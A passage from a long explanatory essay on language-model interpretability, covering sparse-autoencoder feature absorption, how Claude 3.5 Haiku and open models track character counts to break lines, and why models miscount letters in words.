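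Other work suggests that specific latents normally contain more general ones. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of a first and found that many latents break down into simpler parts. In similar earlier work that Chanin and colleagues cite, a latent for "Einstein" broke down into "German", "physicist" and "starts with E". If a second SAE can recover the letter from a word's latent, absorption has moved the information without losing it. Chanin and colleagues suggest that the mismatch between what a latent detects and what it writes could help researchers recover hierarchies.

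A short description of a vector need not match the features the model uses. An SAE with unlimited latents could give every vector its own latent. Karvonen and colleagues point out that this SAE would have an L0 of 1 and perfect reconstruction, but would explain nothing. In early layers, where a token's vector still depends mostly on the token itself, one latent per token would come close to this. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) makes the general point that only the reconstruction term in the training objective is directly tied to the model's behaviour, while the sparsity term is added by the experimenter.

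Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, show how much can depend on that addition. They study a nearly opposite outcome, also under the name of absorption, in which one latent for a family such as "fruit" replaces separate latents for "apple", "banana" and "pear". Suppose that k members of the family are present at once and that each differs from the shared direction by an amount α. Separate latents cost kλ and leave no error, while a single shared latent costs λ and leaves an error of kα². The shared latent is cheaper when

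λ > α²k / (k − 1).

With three members and α = 0.5, the switch comes at λ = 0.375. In artificial data, the switch came within 15 percent of the predicted value in all 30 settings tested. The formula doesn't apply to " short", because a token is only one word and the right-hand side has no finite value for k = 1. But it shows that the same data can yield a "fruit" latent or an "apple" latent, depending on the value of λ that the experimenter chose.

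Whether absorption is a flaw therefore depends on how the model uses the letter. In the ablation test, the model's answer depended on the same direction that the probe finds in S words generally. So the model appears to use one "starts with S" direction for " short" and for other words, while the SAE divides it between two latents. That division misdescribes how the model works, even if it stores the vector efficiently. Latent 1085 would be a fair description if the model treated the s of " short" only as part of that word.

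Someone who looks at the examples on which latent 6510 is most active will conclude that it detects words starting with s, because those examples don't include the words it misses. Chanin and colleagues warn that the same could happen with a latent that seems to detect bias or deception. Absorption also makes circuits harder to trace, since a full account of how the model names first letters would have to include many latents for single words as well as the main ones.

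### Beyond first letters

Absorption is probably worst for first letters, because a token like " short" starts with s in every sentence, so the specific feature never occurs without the general one. But few words guarantee that a sentence is sarcastic or that a speaker is lying. In the four-feature model, when the specific feature occurred without the general one in 5 percent of cases, absorption reduced the general feature's activation by a third instead of eliminating it. For concepts that depend on context, absorption may therefore cause weak activations more than complete gaps, but nobody has established this for real models.

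Absorption also occurs outside spelling. Bussmann and colleagues trained SAEs of different sizes on a small language model trained on children's stories. The SAE with 300 latents had one that responded to female words such as "she", "girl", "Lily" and "Sue". In the SAE with 1,000 latents, the matching latent was inactive on "Lily" and "Sue", which each had their own latent. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents also had separate latents for the two names, but its general latent for female words still responded to both. This case resembles spelling, though, because the names are fixed tokens with a stable meaning, much like words with a fixed first letter.

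*Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) extends the first-letter test to families of concepts in GPT-2. Such an extension needs labelled examples and a probe that works. Even in the letter test, the paper leaves out letters whose probe has an F1 of 0.6 or lower. Karvonen and colleagues found that absorption and other measures based on labelled concepts followed quite different patterns in the small Pythia-160M than in Gemma 2 2B, probably because small models represent concepts such as spelling less well.

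A label can also fail to match the model's own categories. For example, Chanin notes that "is the letter L" may be two features in the model, one for capital L and one for lowercase l. The split latents in Gemma Scope fit this explanation. Researchers can check this for letters by sorting the tokens by case, but they have no such list for a concept like deception, so they can't easily tell whether a latent with gaps is missing part of the concept or whether the model never represented the concept as a single feature.

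## How does a model know when a line of text is full?

Emails, source code and court rulings often have a maximum line width. A model that trains on such documents has to predict the line breaks as well as the words, so it needs some estimate of how many characters the current line holds. This requires a count across all the tokens in the line, while naming a first letter or spelling out a word involves the letters of only one token. The model also isn't told how long each token is.

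In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, predicts when a line will end. They rewrapped ordinary prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters, breaking only between words. The text never states its width, so the model has to infer it from earlier lines. By the third line, Haiku predicted the breaks in the right places with high probability at every width.

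### One line worked through

The study's main example has a line width of 50 characters. Its last, unfinished line is "element with atomic number 13, also called", and the next word is "aluminum". In a companion prompt, the atomic number is 50 and the next word is "tin".

| | "aluminum." | "tin." |
|---|---|---|
| Characters in the line so far | 42 | 42 |
| Line width | 50 | 50 |
| Characters left | 8 | 8 |
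| Length of the next word, with its space and full stop | 10 | 5 |
| Correct prediction | Line break | "tin" |

The earlier lines don't determine the width exactly. The first line of the prompt has 49 characters, and the next word would have brought it to 53, so the limit could be from 49 to 52. At 52, "aluminum." would just fit. Gurnee and colleagues did not study how Haiku combines several earlier lines into one estimate. The model might use the longest line, or an average that gives recent lines more weight.

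To find the steps of the calculation, the researchers used a crosscoder with 10 million features. A crosscoder is a relative of the sparse autoencoder that covers several layers at once. A graph of how these features affect one another on the aluminum prompt suggested that features for the current character count and the width of the previous line activate features for the distance to the edge, which then combine with features for the planned word "aluminum" to predict a line break.

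### How attention adds up token lengths

To count the characters in a line, the model starts from the length of each token, which probes can read from the token's embedding. An attention head can't easily add these lengths, because it divides a fixed total of attention among the positions and so computes a weighted average. The average is four characters whether the line has five four-character tokens or ten, so it doesn't give the length of the line.

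Gurnee and colleagues describe a simple way round this, in which the line break before the current line takes up the spare attention. The head gives every token since the break the same small weight α and leaves the rest on the break, which contributes nothing to the output. If each token contributes its length ℓ along a direction v, the output after j tokens is

α (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓⱼ) v,

which is proportional to the number of characters. With α = 0.05, a line of 42 characters gives 2.1 v however the tokenizer divides it. After 20 tokens there is no attention left on the break, so longer lines would need a smaller weight or more heads.

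Haiku's heads do a rougher version of this. Five heads in layer 0, the first layer, matter most. Each attends only to the line break for the first few tokens of a line, then shifts to the most recent tokens at a point that differs between heads. Head 1, for example, attends to the break for about four tokens and then spreads its attention over the last four to eight. While it attends to the break, its output favours counts of 5 to 20 characters. Once it no longer attends to the break at all, its default is about 40, the total for eight tokens of five characters each. The favoured count is lower when the recent tokens are short and higher when they are long. So each head mainly estimates the number of tokens, multiplies it by a typical length, and then corrects for the actual lengths.

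The output of each layer-0 head moves along a nearly straight line. But the heads respond to different parts of the line of text, so the sum of their outputs changes direction and forms a curve. Heads in layer 1 do much the same, but also use the estimate from layer 0. Gurnee and colleagues measured the result by R², the share of the variation in the true count that a prediction explains. R² was 0.93 for the five heads in layer 0 and 0.97 for eleven heads across both layers. They left the MLPs out of this analysis because attention affected the count about four times as much.

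Haiku seems to compute the line width in a similar way. At each line break, it represents the number of characters since the previous break, using a partly different set of attention heads.

### Ten features and one curve

In layers 1 and 2, ten crosscoder features track the number of characters in the line so far. Each is active over a limited range, such as 35 to 55 characters, and the ranges overlap so that two features are active for most counts. The ranges widen as the count rises. Gurnee and colleagues compare these features to place cells, mouse neurons that are active when the animal is in a particular place. Crosscoders of three different sizes learned very similar ranges, so the ranges are not an artifact of one crosscoder.

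*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways in which a sparse autoencoder can represent a curved set of vectors. A small group of latents can span the whole shape, or many latents can each cover one region of it. Haiku's counting features represent a curve in the second way, with each feature covering one stretch.

To see the curve, Gurnee and colleagues averaged the layer-2 vectors for each count from 1 to 150, then applied principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. Six directions captured 95 percent of the variance among the 150 averages. Within these six dimensions, the averages form a smooth, twisting curve that looks somewhat like a helix. The researchers call this curve the character count manifold (a manifold is a smooth shape within a larger space). Vectors rebuilt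 from the ten features alone follow almost the same curve, with slight kinks.

The count is approximate. When Gurnee and colleagues trained probes to pick the exact count from the vectors after layer 1, the typical error was 5 characters. That is too coarse for the aluminum line, where the word overshoots the edge by two characters. The representation gets sharper over the next two layers, but they don't report the typical error for those layers.

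Two experiments test whether the model uses the curve. In the first, the researchers removed the curve's main directions from an early layer. Haiku's predictions became much worse where the next token was a line break, and changed little elsewhere. If those directions had also carried widely useful information, removing them should have made all predictions worse.

They then changed the count in the aluminum prompt. If μ₄₂ is the average vector for a count of 42 and μ꜀ the average for some other count c, they replaced the vector h with

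h − μ₄₂ + μ꜀

at "called", with a matching change at "also", in three early layers. Doing this only within the six dimensions was enough to change whether Haiku broke the line. As with the letters added to GPT-J's embeddings, this is stronger evidence than removing directions.

### Why a curve works better than a straight line

Haiku stores the count as a position along a curve, even though a linear probe after layer 1 predicts the count with an R² of 0.985. Gurnee and colleagues give two reasons why a curve serves the model better than a straight line.

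If a model represented the number of characters in a line as points along a straight line, neighbouring counts would have to be far enough apart to stand out from noise. If each step has length δ, the vector for 150 is 150 times as long as the vector for 1. The model also rescales its vectors before using them, which removes most differences in length and leaves only differences in direction. The model could instead give each of the 150 counts its own perpendicular direction, but that would use up many dimensions, and a slightly wrong count would look no more similar to the right one than a very wrong count. A curve in a few dimensions can keep all the vectors at a similar length, with neighbouring counts close together and distant ones well apart.

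The other reason is that the model has to compare the count with the line width, and attention compares vectors by their dot product. If count i and width k lie along the same straight line, their dot product is proportional to i × k. This grows when either number grows and has no peak where they match. Now put the counts on a circle, with count i at

p(i) = (cos ωi, sin ωi).

The dot product becomes

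p(i) · p(k) = cos(ω(i − k)),

which is highest when i = k. Rotating the circle by an angle of ωd turns p(i) into p(i + d), and the peak then falls at k = i + d, where exactly d characters are left. A rotation is a linear operation, so the weights of an attention head can carry it out.

A single circle gives a blunt comparison, because the cosine changes slowly near its peak. Adding a circle that turns twice as fast makes the peak narrower. The table shows the similarity between two counts in a simplified case with 150 counts evenly spaced on a closed curve. The five-dimensional version has one constant entry, the original circle and the faster one, all with equal weight:

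| Characters apart | One circle (2 dimensions) | Five dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 15 | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| 30 | 0.31 | 0.00 |
| 45 | −0.31 | −0.25 |
| 60 | −0.81 | 0.00 |
| 75 | −1.00 | 0.20 |

In five dimensions the similarity falls faster but later rises again. Haiku's count vectors have the same pattern, which Gurnee and colleagues call ringing. The vectors for nearby counts are similar, those for more distant counts point in opposing directions, and those for still more distant counts are somewhat similar again. The pattern also appeared in a simulation in which 100 points on a six-dimensional sphere each attracted their closest neighbours and repelled all the others.

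The paper describes such rippled curves as optimal, which is true if each count should resemble only its neighbours and few dimensions are available. Their optimality doesn't prove that training produced the curve for this reason. Haiku's curve is close to the one constructed from circles. Replacing the PCA directions with the same number of pure waves lowers the share of variance explained by at most 10 percent, even though waves can't account for the widening ranges. The resemblance to circles matters for the next step because a linear operation can slide a circle along itself, which isn't possible for many strongly curved lines.

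### Measuring the distance to the edge

The attention heads that compare the count with the width are called boundary heads. An attention head multiplies the vector at the current position by one matrix to get a query, and the vectors at earlier positions by another to get keys. It attends most to the positions whose keys match the query. In a boundary head, the query contains the current count and the key at the last line break contains the width.

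Gurnee and colleagues trained probes for every count and every width, and compared their directions before and after these multiplications. Before the multiplications, each count's direction was most similar to the direction for the same width, but the cosine similarity was only about 0.25. Each count's direction was most similar to that of a slightly larger width afterward, with a cosine similarity close to 1. The head therefore attends strongly to the line break when the line is nearly full, whatever the width. In a randomly chosen head from the same layer, the count and width directions showed almost no relationship.

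Haiku has several sets of boundary heads, usually with about three heads each, and each head in a set rotates the count by a different amount. One head alone would leave some distances ambiguous. In the set that the paper examines most closely, one head's output is nearly the same with 5 characters left as with 17. The other two heads separate these cases, because one varies most between 10 and 20 characters and the other between 5 and 15. The sum of the three outputs forms an evenly spaced curve for the number of characters left, and two dimensions capture 92 percent of its variance. As with the count, removing these dimensions mainly harmed the prediction of line breaks, and replacing the true distance in the aluminum prompt with another changed the probability of a break.

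### Deciding whether the next word fits

A line with eight characters left should continue if the next word is "tin" but break if it is "aluminum". The model therefore needs to represent a likely next word before it can predict whether the line should break, just as it must represent a likely noun to choose between "a" and "an". In the graph of the aluminum prompt, the most influential feature is in a late layer and is active only when the next word would overrun the line. Its two strongest inputs are a feature for producing "aluminum" and one for the approaching edge. The late-layer feature raises the probability of a line break and lowers that of "aluminum". Other features do the opposite when the next word only just fits.

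About nine tenths of the way through the network, Haiku represents the characters left and the length of the next token in nearly perpendicular sets of directions. Both curves are fairly flat there, probably because the numbers involved are small. If they were perfectly straight, with i characters left along a unit vector u and a next word of length j along a perpendicular unit vector v, a single weighted sum would settle the matter:

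(i u + j v) · (v − u) = j − i.

The result is positive when the word is too long. It is 10 − 8 = 2 for "aluminum." and 5 − 8 = −3 for "tin."

Gurnee and colleagues fitted a flat boundary of this kind to average vectors in three dimensions and tested it on real text. It reached an AUC of 0.91, meaning that a randomly chosen line break scores higher than a randomly chosen other position 91 percent of the time. Some of the remaining error occurs because Haiku can't always predict the next word correctly. They don't explain how the model handles words of several tokens, or several likely words of different lengths.

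A more thorough method would take the probability of every word that is too long to fit and move it to the line break. Haiku apparently doesn't do this, because its predictions at the end of a line differ considerably from those for the same text without line breaks.

The count is still useful after the line break. If a line ended eight characters short of the limit, the next word must have at least eight letters, or it would have fit. Haiku has features that record how much room was left, which can help it predict a long word such as "aluminum" at the start of the new line.

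### Character sequences that disrupt the count

If these heads measure a line from its last break, anything that draws their attention elsewhere should distort the count. Gurnee and colleagues searched a wider range of text for places where the counting heads behave differently, and found the sequence "@@", which occurs in git diffs (lists of the changes between two versions of a file). The text after the "@@" can come from the file itself, so it makes sense to start counting there instead of at the line break.

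Inserting "@@" into the aluminum prompt, without changing the length of the line, disrupted Haiku's prediction of the line break. Attention heads that normally attend from one line break to the previous one now attended to the "@@" as well. Haiku showed the same effect when asked directly which of two lines was shorter. Its answers depended on the length of the text after the "@@", as if it had started counting there.

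Unlike "@@", most of the 180 two-character sequences tested lowered the probability of a line break only moderately from its original 0.79, and the break usually remained the top prediction. The few that disrupted it badly were mostly code symbols or delimiters, such as ">>", and many of these also changed where the counting heads attended. This is only a correlation, but restoring the original attention pattern while leaving "@@" in place would test whether the change in attention causes the disruption. If it does, the prediction of a line break should return. Even without that test, the effect of "@@" is good evidence for the account, because the researchers found "@@" by examining the heads rather than by trying out prompts.

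### The count in open models

Outside researchers can't inspect Claude 3.5 Haiku because Anthropic hasn't released its weights. In January 2026, Sinii posted a draft, *Reproduction of the Anthropic's Counting Manifold*, with plots for Llama 3.1 8B but no written findings. In February, Sinii and Balagansky released the finished version, *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026), which covers five model families. They wrapped 1,000 web documents at 150 characters, measured how often each model predicted a line break where one belonged, and trained linear probes for the character count at every layer.

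| Model | Line breaks predicted | Best R² of a linear probe | Layer with the best R² | Variance in three dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 77.9% | 0.87 | 11 | 93.9% |
| Qwen3 8B | 62.5% | 0.85 | 5 | 95.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Not given | 0.79 | 5 | 97.1% |
| Pythia 160M | 36.1% | 0.74 | 3 | 95.4% |
| Pythia 410M | 63.8% | 0.72 | 6 | 97.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 63.9–75.1% (all Gemma 3 models) | 0.49 | 18 | 98.2% |
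| GPT-2 | 12.3–19.7% (all GPT-2 models) | 0.36 | 6 | 78.8% |

Most of these models track the count, but GPT-2 does so poorly at every size. Its largest version predicted 19.7 percent of the breaks, while the much smaller Pythia 410M predicted 63.8 percent. Sinii and Balagansky suggest that the training text matters more than size. This is plausible because a model can learn to wrap lines only from text that contains wrapped lines, but they didn't test it by varying the text. The scores cover only places where a break belonged, so breaking lines too early doesn't lower a model's score.

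The probe scores are a poor guide to performance. Pythia 160M has a slightly higher R² than Pythia 410M but predicts far fewer line breaks, and Gemma 3 4B does well despite an R² of 0.49. Besides tracking the character count, a model needs to estimate the line width and the next word, and it may represent the count in a form that a linear probe recovers poorly.

Sinii and Balagansky point out two differences between the open models and Claude Haiku. In Haiku, the count is already very clear after layer 1, while in the open models it is clearest between layers 3 and 18. The open models also concentrate the count in about three dimensions instead of six, and the curve is less regular in the next three. The comparison isn't exact, because Gurnee and colleagues mixed many line widths, while Sinii and Balagansky used only one and so couldn't measure how the representation of the count varies with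 line width.

The post also reports that in Llama, Qwen and Gemma 2, the curve makes one full turn about every 155 characters, close to the line width of 150. This may be a product of the method, because PCA tends to produce wave-like components from any set of vectors that changes smoothly over a range, and the length of the waves depends on the range. The direction of the turn, which is clockwise in some models and anticlockwise in others, is arbitrary because PCA doesn't determine which end of an axis is positive.

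None of these measurements shows that the open models use the count. Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, tested whether Llama 3.1 8B does. They also found the count most clearly at layer 5, with an R² of 0.86 and 96.8 percent of the variance in three dimensions. At a width of 150 characters, the model's predicted line breaks were off by 7.6 characters on average. Removing the three dimensions raised the error to 22.5 characters, while removing three random dimensions had almost no effect. So the count also has a causal role in an open model.

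Their other results cast some doubt on how much the exact shape matters. They trained a small set of additional weights to move the layer-5 vectors towards an ideal helix, without any reward for predicting line breaks correctly. Over widths up to 300 characters, the average error fell from 13.5 to 7.3 characters. Training on the line breaks themselves brought it down to 4.6. But the helix was only slightly better than simpler targets:

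| What the training aimed for | Average error in characters |
|---|---|
| No additional training | 13.5 |
| An ideal helix | 7.3 |
| The right count from a linear probe | 7.9 |
| A circle | 8.2 |
| Evenly spaced points on a straight line | 8.4 |
| The helix, but in three random dimensions | 10.6 |

Making the count more accurate evidently helps, and most of the benefit doesn't require a helix. But the model itself may not store the count on a straight line, since training towards one may also make the count more precise in other directions.

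Two further tests support the same conclusion. Todd and colleagues copied the improved helix coordinates into the original model, and the error fell only from 13.5 to 12.9. They also removed the three probe directions that define the ideal helix, which did little harm at widths up to 150, although removing the three PCA directions did a great deal of harm. As with the first-letter directions in GPT-J, the model doesn't necessarily rely on the directions a probe uses to read a fact. The helix also fits poorly beyond 150 characters. It explains 69 percent of the variance in the three probe dimensions over counts from 20 to 150, but only 18 percent over counts from 20 to 300, because the curve doesn't make a second turn.

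### What automatic descriptions miss

Sinii and Balagansky also searched public sparse autoencoders for latents that respond to particular character counts. In Llama 3.1 8B, one latent peaks about 62 characters into a line, and in Gemma 2 9B, another peaks at about 69. The 20 latents that vary most with the count peak at positions spread across nearly the whole line, so these models also seem to represent the count with many overlapping latents.

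Public collections of latents usually come with descriptions, which a language model writes after reading passages where each latent is active. Sinii and Balagansky found that these descriptions often sound plausible but miss the counting, though they don't report how many were wrong. Passages that share only their distance from a line break can be about anything, so a reader will look for a common topic or kind of word instead, and in a large enough sample will probably find one.

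Gurnee and colleagues found dozens of features that seemed vaguely related to line breaks, but couldn't tell them apart by reading examples. The differences became clear only when they plotted each feature's activity against the character count in text they had wrapped themselves. They had first tried using only probes and patching, but made little progress because they were looking for the wrong quantities. For example, they hadn't thought to distinguish the character count from the line width, or expected the model to store the width only at line breaks.

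Some common tokens activate none of Haiku's token-length features, and Gurnee and colleagues suspect that feature absorption is the cause.

### A similar countdown in a larger Llama

In *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026) found heads in Llama 3.1 70B that work much like the boundary heads. They started with requests such as one for a ten-word sentence ending in "telescope". Three heads in layer 18 read the requested length from the token after the number. Their combined output grows as the sentence gets longer and is strongest just before the target length.

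The same heads are active when the prompt doesn't state a length. The researchers gave the model two random strings of equal length followed by a third, and the model predicted that the third would end at about the same length. To find where the model stores this length, they copied vectors from a prompt with strings of 10 to 24 characters into one with strings of 30 to 50, only at the marks that close the first two strings. The model then usually predicted that the third string would end at about the shorter length. The model therefore stores the length at the closing marks, as Haiku stores the line width at line breaks.

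The geometry is similar too, as the keys at the closing marks and the queries at the current position lie on matching curves with the same ringing. In two of the three heads, the keys and queries match best when the position equals the target length. The third head matches early positions with longer targets, so it responds further ahead of the end.

Dunefsky and colleagues then searched ordinary text for places where these heads had strong output. They found haiku, cells in text tables, the ends of tweets within news articles, and the 64-character codes known as SHA-256 hashes. This suggests that line wrapping is one use of a more general ability to compare a current position with a target. Two of the study's three authors also worked on the Claude paper, so the study isn't fully independent of it. The study also didn't examine line wrapping itself.

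The evidence for several parts of the line-breaking mechanism still comes only from Claude 3.5 Haiku: how early heads add up token lengths, how the model combines the remaining space with the length of the next word, and why "@@" disrupts the count. Gurnee and colleagues have published feature graphs for a line-break prompt in Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3 4B, whose weights are public, so other researchers can look for these steps in those models.

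## Why do models that can spell a word miscount its letters?

The count Claude 3.5 Haiku keeps for line breaks only has to be roughly right, but counting the r's in "strawberry" requires an exact answer. Models have often miscounted letters even in words they could spell. Spelling is one of the easiest letter tasks because the model only has to produce the letters one after another. To count a particular letter, it must also find each match and add them up, usually before it has written anything.

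### What models can and can't do with letters

*CUTE* (Edman, Schmid and Fraser, 2024) tested 13 open models with 7 to 132 billion parameters on frequent English words, most of them single tokens. The models spelled words very well and were nearly as good at turning spaced-out letters back into a word. They were much worse at telling whether a word contains a given letter, and at inserting, deleting, replacing or swapping letters.

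Each of these tasks also had a version that used words in a sentence instead of letters in a word, and the models did far better on it. Command-R+, one of the largest models, scored 72.8 points lower at inserting letters into words than at inserting words into sentences. It could evidently follow the instruction but had trouble applying it to letters.

A larger benchmark adds questions about number and position. Uzan and Pinter (2025), in *CharBench*, drew on 175,000 strings of 4 to 10 characters and told seven models to reply with a number and nothing else. The table gives the percentage of right answers:

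| Question | Average of seven models | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| How often does this letter occur? | 77.3 | 89.5 |
| How many different letters are there? | 48.0 | 65.5 |
| Where does this letter first occur? | 43.6 | 64.7 |
| Where does it last occur? | 32.4 | 63.1 |

Counting a letter looks fairly easy here, but the score is hard to interpret because a model that usually answers "1" could do well without counting. Most letters in a word occur only once, and Uzan and Pinter balanced the strings by length, not by the correct count.

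Newer models have closed part of the gap. *SyntaxBench* (Larni, Nahed and colleagues, 2026) found that several open models with around 30 billion parameters can almost always tell whether a string contains a letter. They are still very poor at finding text by position. The best model succeeded 6.75 percent of the time at copying the characters between two given positions in a document of 200 to 500 words.

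The leading commercial models of November 2025 could count the r's in "strawberry", but Rabe and colleagues found after a few attempts that small variations still caused errors. An extra r in the word and a stray parenthesis made Gemini miscount.

GPT-J could list a word's letters and still answer yes when asked whether the word contains a letter that isn't in it. The prompt had one worked example with the answer no and one with the answer yes, so the format didn't favor yes. Watkins and Bloom varied the number of examples, but the results were still little better than guessing.

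### The steps in a count

Take "strawberry" as GPT-4's tokenizer splits it, into "str", "aw" and "berry". To answer with a single digit, the model has to do four things in one forward pass:

1. recover the letters of each token;
2. find those that match the letter in the question;
3. add up the matches, 1 + 0 + 2 = 3;
4. turn the total into a high score for the token "3".

To spell the word, the model only has to recover its letters, and it does this over several passes. To say whether the word contains an r, the model doesn't need an exact total, but it still has to recover the letters and match them in one pass.

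Matching is harder than it looks, because the question can name any letter. Let n_r be the number of r's in the word, and let q_r be 1 if the question asks about r and 0 otherwise, with the same notation for the other letters. The answer is then

q_a n_a + q_b n_b + … + q_z n_z.

This formula multiplies the q's by the n's, so no weighted sum of them can compute it. A model that stored all 26 counts for "strawberry" would still need attention or an MLP to select the right one.

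In editing tasks, the model produces its answer over several passes, but it may still have to do a lot of work in each one. *EXECUTE* (2025), a multilingual successor to CUTE, gives the example of adding a b after every e in "there". The answer, "thebreb", will usually consist of tokens with several letters each, so the model has to recover letters, apply the edit and find a token that fits the result, all in the same pass.

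### Probes find the count, but the answer is at chance

In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta and colleagues studied the internal workings of Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 2 to 9 billion parameters as the models counted letters. They used 10,000 prompts such as "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is", and the correct answer was 1, 2 or 3 equally often. They took the model's most probable next token as its answer. Accuracy was close to the 33 percent expected from guessing.

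The models' answers hardly seemed to depend on the word. The Qwen and Gemma models nearly always answered 1, while the Llama models spread their answers almost evenly over the three counts. Most versions trained to follow instructions alternated between 1 and 2, with about 40 percent accuracy.

Datta and colleagues also report that models do worse on vowels and on words with many tokens. But if a model always answers 1, its accuracy on any group of words is the share of those words for which 1 is correct. Long words contain more repeated letters, so these differences may not be evidence of how the model processes vowels or tokens.

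Probes, by contrast, recovered the counts well. Datta and colleagues trained a linear probe for each letter to predict how often that letter occurs in the word. At the word's last token, where the model has to have combined information from several tokens, the probes were more than 80 percent accurate in most layers. Their accuracy was lower at the end of the prompt, but still far higher than that of the model's answers.

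Activation patching experiments tested how the count travels from the word to the end of the prompt, for example by replacing "apple" with "ada" in a question about the number of a's. Information moved from the word and the letter in the question to later positions, starting in the middle layers. But no attention head specialised in carrying it, and the effects were small and scattered over many layers.

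Finally, they applied the logit lens to about 100 wrong answers each from Qwen2.5 3B and Llama 3.2 3B. At each point in the network, they measured the gap

P(the model's final answer) − P(the right answer).

The gap widened towards the end. The last layer raised the probability of the model's usual kind of answer by about 30 percentage points in Qwen and 7 in Llama. The paper also gives the contributions of single components to the gap, in percentage points:

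| Component | Qwen2.5 3B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|
| MLP in the next-to-last layer | 4 | Negligible |
| Attention in the last layer | 9 | 0.2 |
| MLP in the last layer | 8 | 7.5 |

Datta and colleagues conclude that the models often compute the right count and that late components then suppress it.

### Does the model know the count and suppress it?

High accuracy from 26 separate probes doesn't show that a model computes the count needed to answer a question. The model could hold information about every letter without ever computing that count. Each probe handles a single letter, which the experimenter has chosen. The probe for r only has to find n_r, whereas the model must give the right count for whichever letter is in the question, using the same few output tokens every time.

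As in earlier studies, word length and shared tokens may also have helped the probes. The paper doesn't mention matching word lengths, and a test word could share its final token, such as "berry", with a training word.

A more basic problem with the evidence for suppression is that it comes only from wrong answers. Early in the network, the logit lens usually gives every digit a low probability, so the gap between the wrong digit and the correct one starts near zero. It has to be positive at the end because the model chose the wrong digit. The gap must therefore widen somewhere, and the prediction takes shape in the late layers.

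The gap between the probabilities of a wrong answer and the right one can widen even when the right answer becomes more likely. Suppose the right answer is "3", and "1" and "3" both have a probability of 0.05 before the last layer. If "1" has a probability of 0.45 after that layer and "3" has 0.15, the gap has grown from 0 to 0.30, although "3" has become three times as likely.

Running the same analysis on right answers would help show whether Qwen's last layers suppress the correct count or simply favour 1. If they simply favour 1, they will raise the probability of the right answer whenever that answer is 1. In that case 1 would be a default answer, and calling the components behind it suppressors of the correct count would be misleading.

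The paper also points out that probes find the count whether the model's answer is right or wrong. But when a model always answers 1, it is right only by luck, so there is no reason to expect the probes' accuracy to differ between its right and wrong answers.

The patching experiment is similarly limited because it included only prompts on which the model favoured the right answer. The model nearly always answers 1, so the right answer to most of these prompts is probably 1. If the model isn't counting, there may be no counting circuit to find. A search in a model that counts well could find one.

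A default of 1 makes sense for a model trained on ordinary text. Of the eight different letters in "strawberry", seven occur once, so 1 is a good guess for a letter picked at random. Datta and colleagues attribute Qwen's preference for 1 to how common single occurrences are. Something similar seems to happen in models that process video. *RepProbe* (2026) asked such models to count repeated actions, and one of them defaulted to "fifteen" although a probe could read the count from its final layer. How often the models gave each number correlated with how common the number word is in text (r = 0.41).

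### How much hidden letters explain

The usual explanation for miscounting is tokenization: the model can't count letters that it never receives. The most direct way to test this is to train a model that receives every letter. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Byte Language Models*, trained pairs of models of the same size on about the same amount of text. One model in each pair received ordinary tokens, and the other received bytes, which for English text means one character at a time. After brief training on tasks like those in CUTE, the models with 3 billion parameters scored as follows:

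| Task | Tokens, real words | Tokens, random strings | Bytes, real words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spell the word | 81.8 | 99.8 | 100.0 |
| Does it contain this letter? | 78.6 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Delete a letter | 41.1 | 99.0 | 100.0 |
| Replace a letter | 32.0 | 94.8 | 100.0 |
| Insert a letter | 31.5 | 95.1 | 99.8 |
| Swap two letters | 18.0 | 89.5 | 100.0 |

(The scores in the second row are adjusted so that guessing gives 0. The unadjusted accuracy for real words with tokens is 89.3 percent.)

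In the column for random strings, few letters are hidden from the model, because a tokenizer cuts a string like "fxqg" into very short pieces. The same model that inserted letters correctly in less than a third of real words did so in 95 percent of random strings. So it had learned how to insert a letter, but usually failed when it also had to recover the letters from the tokens. Edman and colleagues found much the same in 2024, when most models did at least as well on random strings as on words in every task except turning letters back into a word. In that task, models sometimes "corrected" the string, turning "c q n r w" into "conquer".

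Extra computation doesn't explain the byte models' advantage here. A byte model does more computation on the same text than a token model of the same size, because a word takes up more positions. But the smallest byte model, with 200 million parameters, averaged 99.2 over all the tasks, while the token model with 3 billion averaged 80.8. The byte model is 15 times smaller, so it needs less computation even with four to five times as many positions.

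These results are strong evidence that hidden letters cause most of the failures on editing tasks. But none of the tasks involves counting how often a letter occurs, and the evidence on counting is less clear. Uzan and Pinter found almost no correlation between the number of tokens in a word and whether a model counts its letters correctly (−0.05 on average). They take this as a sign that tokenization matters little for counting. I think the correlation is weaker evidence than that, because most of a word's letters are still hidden when it is split into three tokens instead of two, and the comparison doesn't include words whose letters the model can see.

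The paper reports that long tokens are the main obstacle to answering questions about a letter's position. This holds for GPT-4o, whose accuracy fell more with the length of the token containing the letter than with any other factor measured. But averaged over all seven models, accuracy on first occurrences was more closely related to how far into the word the letter was (−0.31) than to token length (−0.23).

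*SyntaxBench* also has a counting task, but it asks for the length of a string rather than how often a letter occurs. Without written reasoning, models gave the right length for 97.7 percent of English words that are a single token and 46.2 percent of words with six or more tokens. Larni and colleagues attribute the errors to tokenization because random strings were easier than words with the same number of tokens, but the random strings were also shorter, since they have fewer characters per token. If hidden letters were the whole problem, single-token words should be the hardest, because the input shows none of their letters. Models have probably learned the lengths of common tokens and have more trouble adding them up.

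Xu and Ma (2024), in *LLM The Genius Paradox*, tried to expose the letters by altering the words in at least nine ways, such as repeating, swapping or shuffling characters. No alteration helped every model. This result is weak evidence against the tokenization account, because altering a word changes its tokens unpredictably and produces strings the model has rarely seen.

### Why repeated letters cause most of the errors

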